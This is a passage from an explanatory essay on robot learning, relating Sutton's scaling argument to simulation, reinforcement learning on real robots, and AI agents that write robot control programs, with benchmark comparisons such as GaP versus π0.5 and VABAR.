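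A smaller VLM would also cut the delay, but in the StarVLA-α tests the 2-billion-parameter version scored 18 points lower than the 4-billion one on the WidowX tasks. Faster chips would ease this trade-off, and Sutton's argument relies on that kind of progress. Until such chips fit inside a robot, even a company with a million hours of recordings will have to choose between a model that interprets the scene more accurately and one that reacts sooner.

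## Simulation, reinforcement learning and engineered control

Almost every policy described so far learned by copying recorded movements of a robot, a hand-held gripper or a human hand. A robot can also practise and learn from the results, or engineers (and lately AI agents) can write the program that controls it. Practice in a simulator seems closest to what Sutton's essay describes because it turns computation directly into experience, as AlphaZero did with board games. But AlphaZero had the exact rules of chess, whereas a simulator relies on approximations of friction that people wrote down.

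### Learning to walk in a simulator

Engineers start with a virtual copy of the robot and a reward, a number that scores each moment of its behaviour. A made-up reward for a robot told to walk at speed v* might be:

r = 1 − |v* − v| − 0.1·e

Here v is the robot's actual speed and e is the effort its motors make. A fall subtracts another 5 points. If v* is 1 metre a second, a robot that stands still earns 0, and one that walks at 0.9 metres a second with an effort of 2 earns 0.7. The policy begins with random movements, and training makes an action more likely when it led to more reward than expected. Nobody demonstrates walking, but people still choose the weights. If the weight on effort were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the walking robot would earn −0.1 and the policy would learn to stand still.

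More computation gives a robot more practice because many simulated copies of it can train at once. *Fifty Failures a Day* paraphrases NVIDIA's Jim Fan describing ten thousand robots training in parallel. Even at real-time speed, they would gain more than a year of practice every hour. In 21 minutes they would match the 3,500 hours in ABC-130K, the largest open teleoperation dataset, although all their practice would be walking.

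The policy then has to work on a real robot. Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a set of course notes, describes the problem with two equations:

simulator: next state = f_sim(x, u, e)

real world: next state = f_real(x, u)

The state x includes the positions and speeds of the robot's joints, u is the command, and e (here not effort) stands for the simulator's settings, such as mass. The two functions never match exactly. Muratore's *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* traces the errors to omitted physical effects, wrong settings, and the way the simulator divides time into steps.

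The usual remedy is to change e at random during training, so that the policy can't rely on one value of friction or mass. *Randomize, Identify, or Dream* (2026) gives the example of a humanoid whose left ankle bushing has worn down by 0.2 millimetres after 1,200 hours of use. The simulator's designers didn't know about the wear, but a policy trained on many slightly different ankles can treat this one as another variation.

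A policy that must cope with every kind of ground may become overcautious. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) describe a two-stage remedy. A "teacher" policy first trains with information available only in simulation, such as the exact friction and terrain. A "student" policy then learns to imitate the teacher from a history of joint angles and balance readings, which a real robot also has. If the last few steps slipped, the student can infer that the ground is slippery.

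The robot company Figure reported one of the clearest successes. It gathered years of simulated walking in a few hours, and the policy then worked on the real robot without changes, according to Lee's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (2026). In TWIML AI's *Intelligent Robots in 2026* (2026), Nikita Rudin, who heads Flexion Robotics, credits simulation with rapid progress but calls walking far from solved. Camera images make transfer to real robots harder because they add noise.

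### Why gripping is harder

A walking robot can work with only its joint and balance sensors, while a robot that handles objects usually needs cameras. Designers know a walking robot's own weight and shape, but a robot that handles objects has to deal with things nobody has measured. A walking robot can often recover from a small slip on its next step, whereas a robot that lets an object slip may be unable to recover.

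Suppose two fingers hold a full cup weighing 300 grams. If each presses with force F and the friction coefficient is μ, the cup stays up only if 2μF is at least its weight, 2.9 newtons. With μ = 0.5, each finger must press with at least 2.9 newtons. If the cup is wet and μ falls to 0.2, each must press with at least 7.4 newtons. A policy trained across this range could learn to always press with 7.4 newtons, but that might buckle a thin plastic cup. To use less force safely, the robot has to detect when the cup begins to slip, which returns to Brooks's point about touch.

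Real contact is also too complicated to describe with one coefficient. OpenAI spent more than a year working on a robot hand that turns a Rubik's cube before a policy trained in simulation worked on the real hand. Randomised physics therefore replaces much of the data collection for walking, but hand control still needs far more engineering than walking does.

### Learning from the robot's own attempts

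Practice on a real robot avoids the simulator's errors. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence began with a VLA pre-trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. They fine-tuned it on demonstrations of one task, let it attempt the task many times, and trained it again on the results. A person marked each attempt as a success or failure, and sometimes took over to correct a mistake.

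Each step of an attempt earns a reward of −1, and a failure earns a large extra penalty. A second network, the value function, learns to predict from the camera images how much reward remains. For an attempt that ends in success, that is simply minus the number of steps left. The advantage of a stretch of movement compares the result with the prediction:

A = rewards during the stretch + V(after) − V(before)

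If the network predicts 100 more steps, and ten steps later predicts 85, the advantage is A = −10 − 85 + 100 = 5, meaning the robot is five steps ahead of the prediction. If it fumbles the cloth and the network still predicts 95 steps, A = −5. During training, a text label in the policy's input marks the advantage as positive or negative, using a separate threshold for each task. This lets the policy learn from bad attempts as well as good ones. Human corrections are also labeled positive. When the robot is working, the policy always receives the positive label.

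Practice more than doubled the number of successful espressos and mixed laundry items per hour and cut the failure rate roughly in half, compared with the same model fine-tuned only on demonstrations. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. Success rates passed 90% on every main task except mixed laundry.

The best evidence that practice adds something demonstrations lack comes from folding T-shirts and shorts, because the team used no human corrections for that task. After two rounds of 300 attempts, which took at most about 33 hours of robot time given the 200-second limit per attempt, the robot folded 50% more items an hour. In a stricter test, the shirt's collar had to face up, which the earlier policy often got wrong. Two rounds of 600 attempts raised the success rate to 97%. In box assembly, the robot became slower after the first round, then reached twice its original output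 after the second.

The training method mattered as much as the recordings. Amin and colleagues trained two rival reinforcement learning methods on the same T-shirt data, and both fell far short of the new method's output. The study did not include a model trained on an equal amount of extra demonstrations, so the results can't show how many demonstrations would have given the same improvement as the practice.

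This route fits Sutton's later views on experience better than teleoperation does, but only partly, because the policy still started from human recordings and people still labelled, corrected and reset the attempts. More computation also wouldn't make a robot fold a shirt faster, so this kind of experience grows with the number of robots rather than chips.

### Rebuilding real scenes in a simulator

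Vedder proposes to get around that limit with what he calls "Real to (Traditional) Sim to Real". A policy would first learn from recordings, as a language model does, then practise by reinforcement learning in a conventional physics simulator that reproduces a real scene. A laboratory would then put the policy back on the real robot.

The argument rests on what happened to language models. Models trained only to imitate text tended to guess confidently and then treat their wrong answers as evidence. Reinforcement learning scores the whole attempt, so a model that can't recover from an early mistake scores badly. Vedder says most of the computation used to train language models now goes into reinforcement learning. Robots that imitate recordings also have trouble with reliability, and Vedder thinks it is impractical for people to correct a robot by hand on every new task.

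RialTo, an earlier system that The Robot Report describes, already carries out some of the steps. A user scans a room with a phone app, adjusts the reconstruction and adds the joints that need to move. The system then replays real demonstrations in the simulator to give reinforcement learning a starting point.

AI can now do part of the reconstruction. *减少对海量训练数据和人工编程的依赖，AI智能体让机器人快速掌握新技能* (张, 2026) describes an experiment at Berkeley in which researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a simulator and footage of a robot cleaning an inky metal bar with a sponge. In less than an hour, Astra built and tuned a simulation of the scene, including how the sponge deformed. AI agents then used the simulation to write and improve a control program, which wiped the bar on a real robot.

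In one trial, however, the robot knocked the bar over because nobody could judge its weight reliably from the video. The researchers gave the failed attempt back to the AI, which improved the simulation and the program. A camera can record a bar's shape well but reveals little about its weight or friction, so the plan also needs some real attempts.

Success in simulation can depend heavily on the details of the simulator. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same human-written programs in two simulated versions of the tasks in *VABAR*, a benchmark for robots in industrial settings. The programs succeeded at packing syringes 87% of the time in one version and 52.5% in the other. On the harder cable-routing task, the success rates were 46.7% and 5%, though the second version gave the higher score on easy cable insertion. The versions differ in lighting, textures, objects and robot models,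 so simulated contact is only one possible cause of these gaps. But if a program's success rate can drop by about 40 percentage points between simulators, a good score in one is weak evidence that the program will work on a real robot. A policy learned by trial and error in one simulator might depend even more on that simulator's quirks.

Vedder's plan can beat data collection only if the simulation is cheap to build and accurate where it matters. The Berkeley experiment is encouraging about the cost, but it covered only one wiping task, so it provides little evidence of accuracy on zips, cables or food.

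### Putting engineered robots to work first

Goldberg put the data gap at 100,000 years of collection. He would combine learned models with traditional engineering now, rather than wait for a general policy, to make robots reliable enough for customers to buy. The traditional methods use a separate module for each part of the job, so engineers can test, repair or replace each one by itself, whereas a mistake in an end-to-end network is hard to locate.

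Those robots would then record data as they work. Ambi's parcel sorters run on their own but drop a package a few times an hour, and people step in. Remote human operators similarly help Waymo's robot taxis in unfamiliar situations. Both companies use the data to make their robots better at the original job and to train them for a related one. Ambi moved from sorting packages to stacking them, a very different task.

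Robots that do paid work can finance data collection in a way that a laboratory can't. But Goldberg concedes that general robots need variety in their tasks, objects and surroundings, and that most factory robots do work too repetitive to provide it. A robot may learn to stack boxes by handling parcels, but nobody has shown that moving from one neighbouring skill to the next leads to a robot that can tidy a bedroom.

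### Agents that write the control code

Engineered control is expensive because specialists must set it up for every job. Researchers at Berkeley, NVIDIA and Bosch have used AI agents to do much of this work. *GaP* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) focuses on "variational automation", meaning jobs where the robot and workspace stay the same but the objects and their positions vary, as in packing groceries.

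In GaP (Graph-as-Policy), the policy is a diagram of connected steps, each a small program that does something like take a picture, find a pan's handle or plan a path. One agent splits the job into parts, and others build each part from a library of 51 ready-made skills. Software checks that the connections make sense. The system then runs the program in simulation with objects in many positions, and agents examine the failures and change the steps responsible. It rejects any change that lowers the success rate or slows the robot on 100 new test scenes.

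On a task that involved making popcorn on a stove, the first program succeeded 33% of the time. The agents changed the grasping method, then aimed the grasp at the pan's handle, then adjusted where the robot put the pan down. After ten rounds in simulation, which took at most two and a half hours, the success rate was 94%. On a real robot, the program succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts, so its true success rate there is probably between 70% and 97%.

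GaP also did much better than a VLA when objects moved. Each figure below comes from 100 simulated attempts at picking up groceries.

| Method | Standard LIBERO test | Item, basket and distractors moved | Packing six items |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, fine-tuned on LIBERO | 96% | 20% | 18% |
| GaP moves the arm above the object, then π0.5 takes over | 85% | 39% | 66% |
| GaP alone | 95% | 97% | 98% |

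GaP received the shapes of the objects and the layout of the workspace in advance, whereas π0.5 learned from demonstrations with hardly any variation in position. More varied demonstrations might have narrowed the gap. In the second row, however, adding a few lines of engineered movement code more than tripled the trained policy's packing score without any new data.

Precise jobs were harder to complete in full. GaP succeeded in 121 of 130 insertions with real USB-C cables, but filled all seven sockets in a row in only 6 of 10 attempts. In simulated crate washing, it succeeded in 143 of 150 attempts, compared with 148 for an expert's program, a difference that could be due to chance.

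GaP is still slow, taking an average of 67 seconds to pick up and place one real item, while Chen and colleagues put the industry standard at 7. But writing the first program costs about one cent in model fees, and the robot then runs it without calling an AI model. Astra cost up to $12.53 per attempt when it controlled a simulated robot directly. *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) also makes a cost comparison that counts the time spent preparing and testing a program toward each successful run. That time matters for a job the robot does once, but very little in a warehouse that repeats the job a million times.

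On VABAR's harder tests, the agents still fall well short of human engineers. The table gives success rates in the main simulated version, with 30 scenes for each task and difficulty. The averages weight the six tasks equally.

| Task | Human-written program | GaP, written by agents | Coding agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling gears, easier | 100% | 70% | 0% |
| Assembling gears, harder | 90% | 60% | 0% |
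| Inserting a cable, easier | 87% | 37% | 0% |
| Inserting a cable, harder | 30% | 23% | 0% |
| Average of all six tasks, easier | 76% | 39% | 3% |
| Average of all six tasks, harder | 58% | 22% | 2% |

The language model Claude Opus 5 wrote the programs in both of the last two columns, so most of the difference between them came from the robot-specific software and skill library. GaP's agents had the same skills as the human engineers but did worse because of how they combined and adjusted them. In the harder cable test, 96% of failures came from the movement and almost none from seeing or grasping the cable, so contact was again the main obstacle.

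*I changed my mind about world models* (Lorica, 2026) describes how one company, Ambi, tried agents on working robots. In about ten hours, the agents analysed 500 events from Ambi's machines and proposed three fixes. Ambi tested all three in customers' warehouses for ten days. Two made the robots slower, and the third, which added 4.2 packages an hour, is now installed on about 30% of Ambi's American fleet. Based on Ambi's own totals, its robots sort roughly 520 packages an hour, so the gain is about 0.8%. That is worthwhile for ten hours of computer work, but the warehouse tests were necessary because two of the three fixes failed.

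In *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck*, a response to IEEE Spectrum's article on the Berkeley research, O'Shei (2026) objects that agents replace the problem of collecting data with a problem of testing. A program improved in simulation fits the simulator's assumptions and may fail on real motors and noisy sensors. The popcorn result suggests that the gap between simulation and reality can be small for slow pick-and-place work, but Chen and colleagues say that soft objects, moving targets and changing forces need more work.

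### Whether the structure will be overtaken

This may still fit Sutton's argument, since built-in knowledge often helps at first. GaP's graph and skill library may be like the chess rules that engineers once wrote by hand. Tests by Chen and colleagues are compatible with that reading. When they removed the graph, or replaced the team of agents with a single model, the success rate fell to zero, but they used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, and a stronger one might need less help. Extending the library also takes human work, and 25 of the 33 skills in VABAR have been added since May.

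*清华姚班、哈佛学霸，让机器人自己写代码、练技能，终于不用人手把手带了* (刘, 2026) describes RAX, a rival system from Harvard, NVIDIA and other institutions that already does without much of this structure. A general coding agent controls the robot through its cameras and motors, without hand-designed movement skills or teleoperation. It tries things, keeps notes and saves what works as a program. On a task with an air fryer, it needed 44 minutes and 23 analysis scripts before its first successful grasp, but afterwards the robot could repeat the whole routine quickly. More exploration kept improving results in unfamiliar settings, and RAX's average score in simulation was 37.4% above the best baseline. Because the agent improves with more trials, RAX is closer to what Sutton recommends than GaP is.

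But RAX also ends up with structured programs. Its agent finds the structure, whereas Sutton objected to people building it in. He also argued that time spent on human knowledge takes time away from methods that scale, but this matters less when an agent can write and test a control program in an afternoon. A factory can use such a program now and discard it when a better general model arrives. The people who maintain the skill library face a greater risk, since each new general model may make some of their work unnecessary.
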